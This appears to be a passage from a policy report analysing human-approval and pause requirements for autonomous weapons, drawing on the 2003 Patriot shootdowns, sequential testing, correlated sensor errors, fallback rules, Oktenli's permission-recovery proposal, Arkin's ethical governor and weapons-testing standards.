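Signs of protection take time to find partly because many of them are movements. Eye-tracking of the drivers suggests that people first find the objects in a scene and then follow them. For the first few seconds the drivers looked about equally at the road and the mirrors, and later they mostly watched the road. An operator who is still counting figures in a trench may miss one of them dropping a rifle.

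Haste causes more errors when the picture is poor. Lu and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which radiologists looked for cancers on X-ray images. With unlimited time, they found 98 per cent of the obvious cancers and 74 per cent of the subtle ones. With a quarter of a second, they found 70 and 30 per cent, a drop of 28 percentage points for the obvious cancers and 44 for the subtle ones. Any operator would have far longer than a quarter of a second, but a white cloth a few pixels wide is also a subtle sign. Boettcher's team and Adomeit set no time limit in their tests of blurred and thermal images, so their figures are roughly the best that a hurried operator could achieve.

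### Trusting the machine too much

People tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing research on time-critical military software, argues that the bias is stronger when people have less time to decide.

The checkpoint experiment suggests that warning people their map is out of date is not enough to stop them shooting at friends. Bryant and Smith tested 24 volunteers and discarded the results of one. Each played one round with an up-to-date map, one with a ten-second delay that nobody had mentioned, one after being told about the delay, and another with an up-to-date map. The players hit over 90 per cent of enemies in every round. Telling them about the delay did not detectably reduce how often they shot at friends. On the published statistics, the change of map accounts for about a third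 of the variation in this error, once differences between individuals are set aside. Perhaps the players treated the absence of a friendly dot as proof of an enemy, even when they knew the dots were old.

This was a simple game with one figure on screen at a time, but an operator who read "no sign of surrender detected" as "not surrendering" would be making a similar mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

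Automation bias can lead operators to fire on friendly aircraft. The Patriot is an American air defence system that can run almost entirely automatically. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars.

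The British inquiry found several causes. Caplin (2004), then a defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its rules for self-defence, and that a failure in the aircraft's friend-or-foe identification system had contributed. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary adds that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". FlightGlobal reported that the battery was also working alone because some of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that the US investigation found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

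Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the Tornado case to show how little time operators get, saying that less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact. The British inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still made the wrong decision, which suggests that time alone would not have saved the Tornado.

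The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A pause can therefore help by allowing time for new evidence to arrive, even if the operator's thinking doesn't improve in the meantime.

The second shootdown happened after the Army had added a pause. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who studied the system for 35 years, describes the events. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic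 missile at the expected location, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He blames misplaced trust in the system, inadequate training and the difficulty of staying alert, which a general described to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

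Other explanations put more weight on equipment and organisation. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, criticised friend-or-foe identification, poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating designed for heavy missile attacks. In fact, friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights and there were only nine ballistic missiles to engage. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success, since Patriots almost certainly stopped all nine, but it still recommended more oversight and control by operators. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the operators' other skills decline. Ding (2024) argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors about how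 to develop the software were central to the accidents.

The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's engagements in that war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Both crews believed they were firing at incoming missiles, so the five-second rule's exemption for intercepting munitions would probably have covered both attacks. The July 2026 House bill has a similar gap. An exemption that depends on how the computer classifies the target will fail when the computer is wrong. It would be safer to exempt a weapon only if it cannot physically harm a crewed aircraft or a person on the ground, though few missile defences could meet that test.

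### When silence permits the attack

The Patriot's semi-automatic mode requires an operator's approval. Its automatic mode, like a timed delay, gives the operator refusal-only control.

The difference between the two forms matters most when the operator runs out of time. As an invented example of how each form fails, suppose that weapons send 1,000 requests, of which 100 concern protected people, and that an operator who finishes checking a request gets it right nine times out of ten.

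| Requests finished in time | Wrong strikes, approval | Wrong strikes, refusal-only | Wrong holds, approval | Wrong holds, refusal-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 28 | 252 | 72 |
| 50% | 5 | 55 | 495 | 45 |

As time pressure rises, requiring an operator's approval causes more wrong holds, while letting the weapon fire unless the operator refuses causes more wrong strikes. After a wrong hold, the operator can often still approve the strike later, but nobody can undo a strike. For attacks on people, this is a strong reason to prefer requiring approval.

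Refusal-only control makes more sense against a large missile attack. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such an attack could overwhelm operators who had to authorise every shot, and that near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary in that case.

Approval keeps its advantage only if operators let a request lapse when they have not finished assessing it. If they press "yes" to clear the screen, the table would show the same wrong strikes under both forms. In Hawley's experience, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules.

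### One operator and many weapons

An operator who takes 20 seconds per decision can handle three requests a minute if they do nothing else. If four arrive each minute, the queue grows by one a minute. After ten minutes, ten requests are queued, and the newest will wait about three minutes before the operator opens it.

Real requests come at irregular intervals, so queues form well before the operator is fully occupied. If requests arrive at random and each takes the same time, the average wait is:

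*average wait = decision time × share of time busy ÷ (2 × (1 − share of time busy))*

The table assumes that each weapon sends one request every ten minutes.

| Weapons | Requests per minute | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 33% | 5 s |
| 20 | 2 | 67% | 20 s |
| 25 | 2.5 | 83% | 50 s |
| 30 | 3 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Even with only ten weapons and an operator who is idle two-thirds of the time, the average wait is longer than the 4 seconds the small attack drone has. A circling munition could wait 20 seconds, which is less time than it takes to fly one full circle. The waits for a swarm are longer than these averages because its requests arrive together. If ten drones reach a trench at once, it will be three minutes before the operator opens the last request.

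A five-second minimum would not solve this if the clock started when the weapon sent its request. Under refusal-only control, all ten drones would attack before the operator had finished with the first. The clock should start when the request opens on the operator's screen. The rule should also limit how many weapons one person supervises, or at least how many can have requests open at once.

Giving the operator very little to do doesn't solve the problem either. Hawley says people are very poor at staying alert over long periods when nothing unusual happens. Someone who sees one request in a six-hour shift may have plenty of time to judge it but still be slow to understand what they are looking at.

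### Displays and controls that help

There is some evidence that showing operators a reason *not* to fire helps them avoid shooting at friends. In an earlier round of the checkpoint game, Bryant and Smith gave 24 volunteers a rifle with a small box that lit up blue when they queried a friendly soldier. The volunteers shot at significantly fewer friends and hit more enemies than when they played without any aid. An up-to-date map helped about as much. The type of aid accounts for about a quarter of the variation in shots at friends, again setting aside differences between individuals.

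The box was never wrong, though, and a blurred shape that might be a white cloth is much weaker evidence than a blue light. The lack of a light also does not prove that someone is an enemy, since civilians do not carry the transponder. Still, the result supports a display that shows the operator any possible sign of surrender, injury or civilian presence before the approve button becomes available. A confidence score alone would not show these signs. In the scenario that opens Americans for Responsible Innovation's article, a naval officer sees that the system is 94 per cent confident but has no time to ask what accounts for the other 6 per cent.

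The F-18 shootdown suggests a simpler precaution. Ending a pause and authorising an attack should require separate controls, so that nobody can fire a weapon by setting it to ready.

The evidence that better training helps is mixed. After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added training scenarios like the two shootdowns. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He recommends hands-on practice with difficult cases, over a much longer period than the Army allowed. The driving research gives this some support, since more frequent drivers were better at judging distances and speeds.

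Asking operators whether they had enough time is a poor way to check any of these designs. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people who felt short of time did not do significantly worse than those who felt they had plenty. Warnings on the screen are also unreliable, because the checkpoint players were told that their map was out of date but ignored this or could not use it. If a picture is too old to support a decision, the software should disable the approve button until a new one arrives.

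## What the weapon should do with incomplete evidence

Waiting helps only if new evidence arrives during the pause, as it probably would have before the Tornado shootdown. A drone may get close enough for a sharper picture, or a soldier may drop a rifle while the operator watches. Otherwise, the evidence is still incomplete when the pause ends, and somebody must have decided beforehand what the weapon does next.

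### When to stop looking

During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald devised a way to test goods without fixing the size of the sample in advance. The inspector keeps a running score and stops as soon as it crosses an upper or a lower limit. A weapon could treat repeated looks at a person in the same way, multiplying its score after each look by:

*likelihood ratio = chance of this reading if the person is fighting ÷ chance of this reading if the person is surrendering*

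The score starts at 1. Above the upper limit the weapon may fire, below the lower limit it holds fire, and in between it keeps looking. Wald's approximate limits are:

*upper limit = (1 − b) ÷ a*

*lower limit = b ÷ (1 − a)*

Here *a* is the acceptable chance of striking someone who is surrendering, and *b* is the acceptable chance of holding fire on someone who is fighting.

Suppose a rule sets *a* at 1 in 1,000 and *b* at 1 in 20. The limits are then 950 and about 0.05. If the software reads a single look correctly nine times in ten, each "fighting" reading multiplies the score by 9 and each "surrendering" reading divides it by 9. Three "fighting" readings in a row give 729, which is below 950, so the weapon needs a fourth. Two "surrendering" readings in a row make it hold fire.

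On average, this test takes about five looks at someone who is fighting and two or three at someone who is surrendering. A weapon using it would strike about one surrendering person in 6,600. A test that always took the same number of looks would need nine to be as accurate.

Wald's test has no deadline, but most attacks do. *CC-AOS* (2026), a paper on decisions with a fixed time limit, explains that the value of another observation then depends on the time left. The standard solution starts with the last look before the commit point, when the only choice is to fire or hold, and works backwards, comparing deciding with waiting at each earlier look. With this method, the weapon needs less evidence to fire as the commit point approaches, because waiting offers less benefit. That may be efficient, but a rule to protect people should set a minimum level of evidence that applies until the last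 moment, and treat running out of time as a reason to hold fire.

### Why 30 frames can be worth fewer than two

A camera recording 30 frames a second would supply four readings in about an eighth of a second. But if a strap across a soldier's chest looks like a rifle in one frame, it will probably look like a rifle in the next. In the extreme case, where every error repeats, software that misreads one surrendering person in ten in the first frame would misread the same people in every later frame. The weapon would then strike one surrendering person in ten instead of one in 6,600. Wald's method relies on the readings being independent, and *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that when they aren't, the two-limit test is generally no longer the best one.

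The loss can be calculated. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this formula for AI systems that answer the same question repeatedly:

*equivalent number of independent looks = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Here *n* is the number of looks and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together.

| Correlation | 10 frames | 30 frames | 300 frames | Upper limit |
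|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a full second of video provides less information than two independent looks, and nine more seconds add almost nothing. Video of any length can provide no more information than 1 ÷ *ρ* independent looks, where *ρ* is the correlation. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found limits of this kind for dependent sources in general.

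The correlation for drone video would have to be measured, but results from AI language models are discouraging. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that even nine different models, from seven families, were worth only about two independent judges. These models were assessing text, so the figures don't apply to cameras, but they are consistent with the failure of all three of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors in the darkest images.

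Whether more frames help depends on what causes the errors. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for automated cars, gives the example of software that misjudges where an oncoming car is. Errors caused by rain can be treated as independent, but errors caused by the car's reflective surface will keep occurring. Drifting smoke is more like the rain, because it may clear for a moment. A branch that hides a soldier's hands is more like the reflective surface, and the weapon has to move to get a clear view.

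The circling munition completes a circle every 26 seconds, so a quarter circle takes 6.5 seconds and gives it a view of the person from a new side. If errors from the two sides have a correlation of only 0.1, the two looks provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Ten frames from one side provide the same amount if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Some evidence suggests that a second viewpoint catches different mistakes. *Failing to Learn* (2017) looked for a detector's errors in street scenes from a video game by comparing successive frames and, separately, by comparing the views from a pair of cameras. For one detector, the comparison over time flagged 13,205 likely errors and the paired cameras flagged 8,572, but only 2,637 appeared on both lists. Some of the flags will have been false alarms.

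The length of gaps in detection matters too. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes simulations of one car following another, in which the length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. Even a car that detected the vehicle ahead fairly rarely could avoid hitting it if the gaps were short. For a weapon, losing sight of someone's hands for two seconds just before the commit point is worse than losing ten scattered frames.

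A rule that requires views from two clearly different angles, or from two types of sensor, would be better than one that demands 30 consecutive frames, which would sound strict but achieve little. The rule should also limit how long the weapon may lose sight of the target before it must restart the check.

### How sure is sure enough

The limits in Wald's test came from error rates that somebody had chosen. Another way to set them is to compare the harm done by each mistake. If the aim is to keep the expected harm as low as possible, the weapon should fire only when:

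*probability that the target is lawful > harm of a wrong strike ÷ (harm of a wrong strike + harm of a wrong hold)*

If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a wrong hold, the weapon should fire only when the probability that the strike is right is at least 99 per cent. The score that corresponds to that probability depends on how common surrender is among the people the weapon encounters.

| Harm of a wrong strike compared with a wrong hold | Certainty needed | Score needed if 2% are surrendering | Score needed if 50% are surrendering |
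|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | None | 1 |
| 9 times | 90% | None | 9 |
| 99 times | 99% | 2 | 99 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 20 | 999 |

"None" means that the weapon could fire without checking, because 98 per cent of the people it meets are lawful targets. This is the main weakness of a threshold based only on harm. Article 41 protects each person who surrenders, even if the rest of the unit is determined to fight, so a requirement should set a minimum score for the check itself, whatever the starting odds. The odds are also guesswork, since a commander who expects fierce resistance may be facing a unit that is about to collapse.

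If a ship's gun wrongly holds fire, the crew may die. An evidence threshold for firing that would be reckless for attacks on people may therefore be reasonable for an object approaching at the speed of a missile.

The ICRC objects to the whole approach because, it says, deciding whether someone is a civilian in cases of doubt takes a qualitative judgement in context, which nobody can reduce to numbers coded into a target profile. This is a good reason not to treat meeting a threshold as proof that a strike is lawful. It is a weaker reason for leaving thresholds out of the rule, because any weapon that classifies targets has a threshold, and an engineer will set it if the rule doesn't.

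### Letting the classifier answer "unknown"

Software that has to choose between "fighting" and "surrendering" will choose one of them even when the scene is unlike anything in its training data. It might label a soldier kneeling with his palms pressed together as "fighting" only because his hands are not in the air. Designers can avoid this by allowing a third answer, "unknown".

The weapon should give that answer when the score is still between the two limits, the image has too few pixels or too little light, or the readings contradict each other. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes several ways to detect such contradictions. One monitor checks for flickering, because a real object should not keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames. Another learns the usual apparent size of objects in different parts of the picture and flags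 any that don't fit.

Neither would catch a mistake that stays the same in every frame, such as the strap that always looks like a rifle. Smoothing out flicker is also risky. When a rifle disappears from the picture, the cause may be a detection error, or the soldier may have thrown the rifle away. The monitor should therefore make the weapon hold fire, and not fill in the missing rifle from earlier frames.

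Holding fire on the third answer, "unknown", prevents lawful strikes as well as wrong ones. In the earlier example, the weapon struck 10 surrendering people and 855 lawful targets. Suppose it now classifies 8 of those 10 people and 150 of the lawful targets as "unknown". Wrong strikes fall from 10 to 2, but the weapon also passes up 150 lawful strikes, at least until another look settles some of them. If it may fire on "unknown", all 10 people die as before.

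### Four fallback rules

A fallback rule determines what the weapon does when it cannot complete the check.

| Fallback rule | Where it makes most sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fire anyway | Defence against an incoming missile | Any fault in the check becomes permission to strike |
| Keep watching | A circling munition that still has fuel and a view of the target | Defenders may shoot it down |
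| Return | A reusable weapon with enough range | It needs working navigation and comes back armed |
| Self-neutralise | A weapon that cannot return | It leaves explosives on the ground |

Some weapons can already keep operating when their link fails. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing contact. The V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, can reportedly choose and attack targets where radio control is impossible. The difference matters for a rule about lost links because the Switchblade finishes an attack that a person chose, though on aging information, while the V2U may attack something that nobody has looked at.

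For attacks on people, the other three rules work best in sequence. The weapon keeps watching while it has power to spare, then returns if it can, and otherwise makes itself harmless over empty ground. Self-neutralising disables the warhead so that it cannot explode. Self-destruction gets rid of the explosive but can injure anyone underneath.

Directive 3000.09 already contains a fallback rule. Its 2023 version says that weapons must complete their attacks within a time, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". The 2012 version limited only the time, as Scharre (2023) points out in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the Directive. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, reads the new wording as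 ruling out any weapon without limits on both time and area.

Under the clause, a failed check is a reason to stop only if passing the check is one of the commander's constraints. Drafters could therefore add a pause-and-verify requirement to the Directive with a single line making the check a constraint on every attack against people. Scharre also notes that the clause is weaker than it was, because testing once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

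The ICRC goes further and wants users to be able to supervise a weapon and deactivate it in time. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that stops it working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. Earlier treaties set similar requirements for other weapons. A 1907 treaty required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, each small bomb they contain can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

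These features limit how long a weapon stays dangerous. They do not protect anyone in front of it while it still works, so they can only supplement a check.

### Oktenli's proposal

The rules so far deal with missing evidence, but evidence often comes and goes, as when a jammed link returns for a few seconds. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed this problem in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point.

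He starts from the fact that every autonomous weapon has a set of actions that its software may carry out without fresh human input. A well-designed weapon loses some of these permissions when its evidence gets worse. But if it regains them as soon as one reading crosses back over a threshold, it may switch repeatedly between holding fire and being free to attack. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping". Thermostats avoid a similar problem by switching on and off at different temperatures, and he wants an equivalent for weapons, in four steps:

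1. Before the weapon enters service, its makers define what evidence each action needs. Navigating needs less than tracking a target, and tracking needs less than attacking. Lawyers and military reviewers examine the list.
2. If a mandatory condition fails, the weapon loses the permission at once. It gets it back only after the evidence has stayed good for long enough, or after independent confirmation, new input from an operator, or some combination of these.
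3. The permission applies only to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, the sensor image, the navigation fix or the software version changes before the attack, the weapon needs a new permission.
4. Testers attack the recovery process itself. They record what the weapon is permitted to do at each moment under jamming and deception, and look for permissions that return too early.

Oktenli sets no standard recovery time, because a gun facing a mass of incoming missiles needs a different one from a munition circling near civilians. The tables below assume a recovery time of ten seconds and three conditions: a working link, a good enough image and an unbroken track of the same target.

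| State | What the weapon may do | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Attack the target that passed the check | If any condition fails, it goes to Hold at once |
| Hold | Fly, search, track and transmit | When all the conditions are met, it goes to Recovering |
| Recovering | The same as in Hold | If any condition fails, it goes back to Hold. After ten unbroken seconds and a new check, it goes to Permitted |

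Suppose a target passes the check at the start, and an enemy then jams the link on and off.

| Time | Link | Permission returns with the link | Oktenli's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Working | Permitted | Permitted |
| 12 s | Jammed | Hold | Hold |
| 20 s | Working | Permitted | Recovering |
| 23 s | Jammed | Hold | Hold |
| 31 s | Working | Permitted | Recovering |
| 34 s | Jammed | Hold | Hold |
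| 42 s | Working | Permitted | Recovering |
| 52 s | Working | Permitted | Permitted, if a new check is passed |

Under the simpler rule, the weapon can attack at 20 seconds based on a check that is 20 seconds old. Three seconds of clear signal are more than enough, because the small drone needs only about one second to get from its commit point to its target. The enemy also gains some control over when the weapon can fire. Oktenli's approach solves both problems, though nothing can help after the weapon passes its commit point.

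The ten seconds allowed for recovery must suit the weapon. A small drone that identifies a person four seconds before its commit point does not have ten seconds to recover on the way in, so a single interruption would require it to stop or turn away.

The proposal is a design principle and includes no trial results. Its third step is the most useful for a drafter because it rules out checking one person and then attacking another, which a simple pause allows.

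### Whether jamming would create a safe zone

If a weapon holds fire when its evidence is poor, an enemy can protect itself by degrading that evidence. Armies turned to autonomy largely to escape this problem. A former Pentagon official argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine has shown that AI-enabled weapons are necessary because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. A rule that stops the weapon whenever its communications link fails would give up much of the advantage of autonomy.

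Oktenli raises the objection himself. He replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors, navigation and communications, and that leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged does not defeat those attacks but "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He wants designers to decide in advance what the weapon can still do in poor conditions. It should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed, so a jammed munition could keep navigating, following its target, relaying data or moving to a better position. It might also still be allowed to attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while other classes would need fresh confirmation from outside.

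Relying on a weapon's onboard sensors when the link drops works well where the targets are objects. A tank or a radar remains a lawful target without the link, and the sensors can often confirm what it is. A jammer that transmits continuously also reveals its position.

This answer is much weaker for infantry. Nobody has shown that onboard sensors can reliably recognise surrender, so soldiers would belong to the class that needs outside confirmation, and jamming would protect them from this weapon. If the designers put soldiers in the other class, the weapon would only have to run a self-check whenever the enemy jammed its communications. Oktenli does not say who should decide which class a target belongs to.

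He also leaves a problem with brief, repeated jamming. He warns that it can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, and his slow recovery stops an enemy from using it to hand permission back to the weapon. But slow recovery also makes it a very efficient way to keep the weapon from firing. With a ten-second recovery time, one short burst every nine seconds is enough to deny permission indefinitely. Random interruptions have a similar effect:

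| Chance of an interruption in any second | Average time to get ten clear seconds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19 s |
| 30% | Nearly 2 min |
| 50% | 34 min |

The last figure is most of a Lancet-3's 40-minute endurance. Shortening the recovery time or requiring eight good seconds out of the last ten would help, but either change would make it easier for a brief clean interval to restore permission too soon. New approval from an operator could replace the wait, but even an operator who is already watching needs about 4 seconds, and the gaps in the example last only 3.

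For attacks on people, the drafters probably have to accept some safe zones. These zones would be only partly safe, because jamming a radio link doesn't stop artillery or a drone controlled by cable, and defenders in Ukraine lack the power and people to jam day and night.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and two colleagues described a prototype "ethical governor", a separate component that can block a weapon's attack. They developed it with US Army funding and named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

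The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a cultural landmark". It then compares these with a list of prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them match. If none match, it looks for an instruction to attack this kind of target, and without one the weapon still holds fire. Finally, it searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least damage to civilians, and blocks the attack if even that damage would be excessive relative to the target's importance.

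Arkin's team tried it in a simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside its approved area, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, the governor found a release point that spared a hospital and an apartment block but might kill the people in a taxi, and allowed the attack.

Both scenarios depended on facts that a map or a clear identification can supply. The design also requires the weapon to spare surrendered and wounded people and notify friendly forces to take them prisoner. This depends on the sensors recognising them, and Arkin's team called accurate identification of targets, with a measure of certainty, a "major assumption" of the research. The governor compares that certainty with a threshold set before each mission. If the certainty is too low, the weapon could manoeuvre to improve it.

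Oktenli focuses on what happens when the evidence changes. Arkin's governor recalculates its evidence each time the software proposes an attack, and the 2009 design describes no waiting period after a failure, so one clean reading could restore permission. Oktenli also gives the software a smaller role. People would do the legal review beforehand and the software would enforce the conditions they approved, whereas Arkin's governor applies coded versions of the laws of war during the mission.

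Two features of the governor are still worth copying. The weapon holds fire unless it has a positive reason to attack, so finding no warning signs is never enough. Changing the laws of war coded into it requires special permission from two people, which would make it harder for a single commander under pressure to switch off the check.

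## Testing the requirement and limiting where it applies

A weapon could have all of these safeguards and still strike people who are surrendering. Only trials can show how often it does so, and it takes a great many trials to show that a failure is rare.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a rule allows a weapon to strike no more than 1 in 1,000 of the surrendering people it encounters. Testers send it, without its warhead, at volunteers who act out surrenders. If the true rate of wrong strikes is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers commonly reject any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a simple approximation:

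*highest rate that is still plausible = 3 ÷ number of clean trials*

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong strikes is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a single wrong strike. The multiplier of 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Trials against soldiers who keep fighting don't count towards this total, because they only show how often the weapon wrongly holds fire.

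Any failure during the test raises the number:

| Wrong strikes during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

The testers have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. Otherwise a manufacturer could keep adding trials until the weapon happened to pass.

These numbers cover only one set of conditions. Four levels of visibility, three distances and five ways of surrendering make 60 combinations, and testing each one separately takes 180,000 clean trials. At ten minutes per trial, one team working eight hours a day for 250 days a year would need 15 years.

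Even a very good weapon would almost certainly fail such a test. If its true rate of wrong strikes were 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the rule requires, it would have a 74 per cent chance of a clean record in any one combination, but it would make about 18 wrong strikes across all 60. A realistic plan has to either allow some failures, which requires even more trials, or set a looser limit. A limit of 1 in 100 would take 18,000 clean trials, or about 18 months for the same team.

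The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 volunteers each surrender 100 times, the software may repeatedly misread the same person's posture or clothing. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same volunteer, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as about 275 independent ones. If the software made no errors, the test would then support a claim that its error rate is below about 1 in 90.

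Testers can save effort by running only 20 combinations, chosen to include every pairing of visibility level with distance, distance with signal, and signal with visibility level. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't measure the failure rate in the other 40 combinations. Estimating those rates from similar combinations that were tested assumes that performance changes gradually, and the detectors that found nobody in dim light are a reason to doubt that.

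### Simulation, actors and software updates

A computer can run 180,000 simulated attacks far faster than a team could carry out the same number of field trials. Simulation works best where engineers understand the physics, as with the distance a munition needs to pull out of a dive or the delay over a satellite link. It is also a safe way to test whether the weapon follows its fallback rule when jamming starts half a second before the commit point.

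Simulating what the camera sees is harder, and training on artificially darkened pictures barely helped with real dark ones. Live trials can check a simulation, but 300 live trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100. They can't confirm a simulated rate of 1 in 1,000, so accepting that rate still depends largely on trusting the simulation.

Recorded video is a useful compromise because testers can film a surrender once and run each new version of the software on it. But a recording cannot show what the weapon's camera would have captured if the weapon had turned or slowed down. CNAS (2025) also warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with how a system performs in operations.

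Actors are another weak point, because they know what the test is for and usually finish the gesture. A real soldier may raise only one arm because the other is broken. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing acted and real surrenders. Testers could get more variety by asking tired volunteers from several countries to surrender in their own way, without telling them which gestures the software recognises. Video from real wars would help too, but most of it probably shows surrenders that a pilot recognised, so it would leave out many of the hardest cases.

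These results apply only to the version of the software that the testers used. An update meant to improve the detection of trucks may change how the weapon classifies a kneeling person. Compressing the software to fit a cheaper processor can also change its behaviour. If the maker issues an update every month, nobody can repeat years of trials each time. A workable rule might require a full rerun on recorded video and a smaller set of live trials after every change, and the complete programme only after changes to the camera or to the software that performs the check.

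### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets out how the US armed forces must test AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions. Several of its provisions suit a pause-and-verify requirement well.

Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, so that developers can't tune the software to pass. The set should represent real operations, include situations unlike those in the training data, and allow for faulty inputs. Simulation must go through its own verification and approval, and the manual treats it as a complement to live data. Tests of how well the system survives attack must include attempts to deceive the software and poison its data.

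The manual also extends testing beyond the point when troops receive the system. Programme managers must specify which changes will trigger new tests, and testers must support both monitoring in the field and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if problems appear. According to the manual, training the same model twice on the same data can produce different results, so retraining alone is a reason to test again.

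The manual requires test plans to include accuracy, precision and recall, but it does not set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate. The choice of measure matters because software can have high overall accuracy and still miss surrenders. A drafter could turn the manual into a real standard by setting a minimum recall for surrender, which is the share of surrendering people whom the software recognises.

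The manual's largest gap is that it does not cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or generative AI. The department intends to add them when testing methods mature. For now, the manual would not apply to a vision-language model that judged whether someone was surrendering.

### Spider, a landmine that needs an operator

The US Army has tested operator approval with a munition called Spider, which it developed to replace anti-personnel landmines. When a person disturbs a tripline, an operator receives an alert and can fire grenades from up to 4 km away. A Spider field has up to 63 control units, each with up to six grenade launchers.

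Spider could originally also attack by itself. By the end of 2008, the Army had removed that ability because of congressional interest and budget decisions, according to *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. After a test in early 2009, DOT&E concluded that the loss of the autonomous mode and the complexity of the equipment had reduced a unit's ability to control the munitions and fight with them.

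The next test, in May 2010, went much better. Soldiers set up the munitions on time, maintained them and achieved lethal effects in 15 of 16 missions. DOT&E attributed this partly to better training and observation posts, and found that success depended on good communication between the operator and the observer. So approval worked when an observer could see the intruder and talk to the operator.

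The hardware was less reliable. Only 9 of 30 control units survived the required number of reuses. A safety feature that permanently disables a unit after tampering also disabled 22 of 43 new units that nobody had tampered with. A safeguard that fails this often gives soldiers a strong reason to look for a way around it. The Army changed the hardware and software, and DOT&E reported that a test in late 2012 showed the reliability and reuse problems had been solved.

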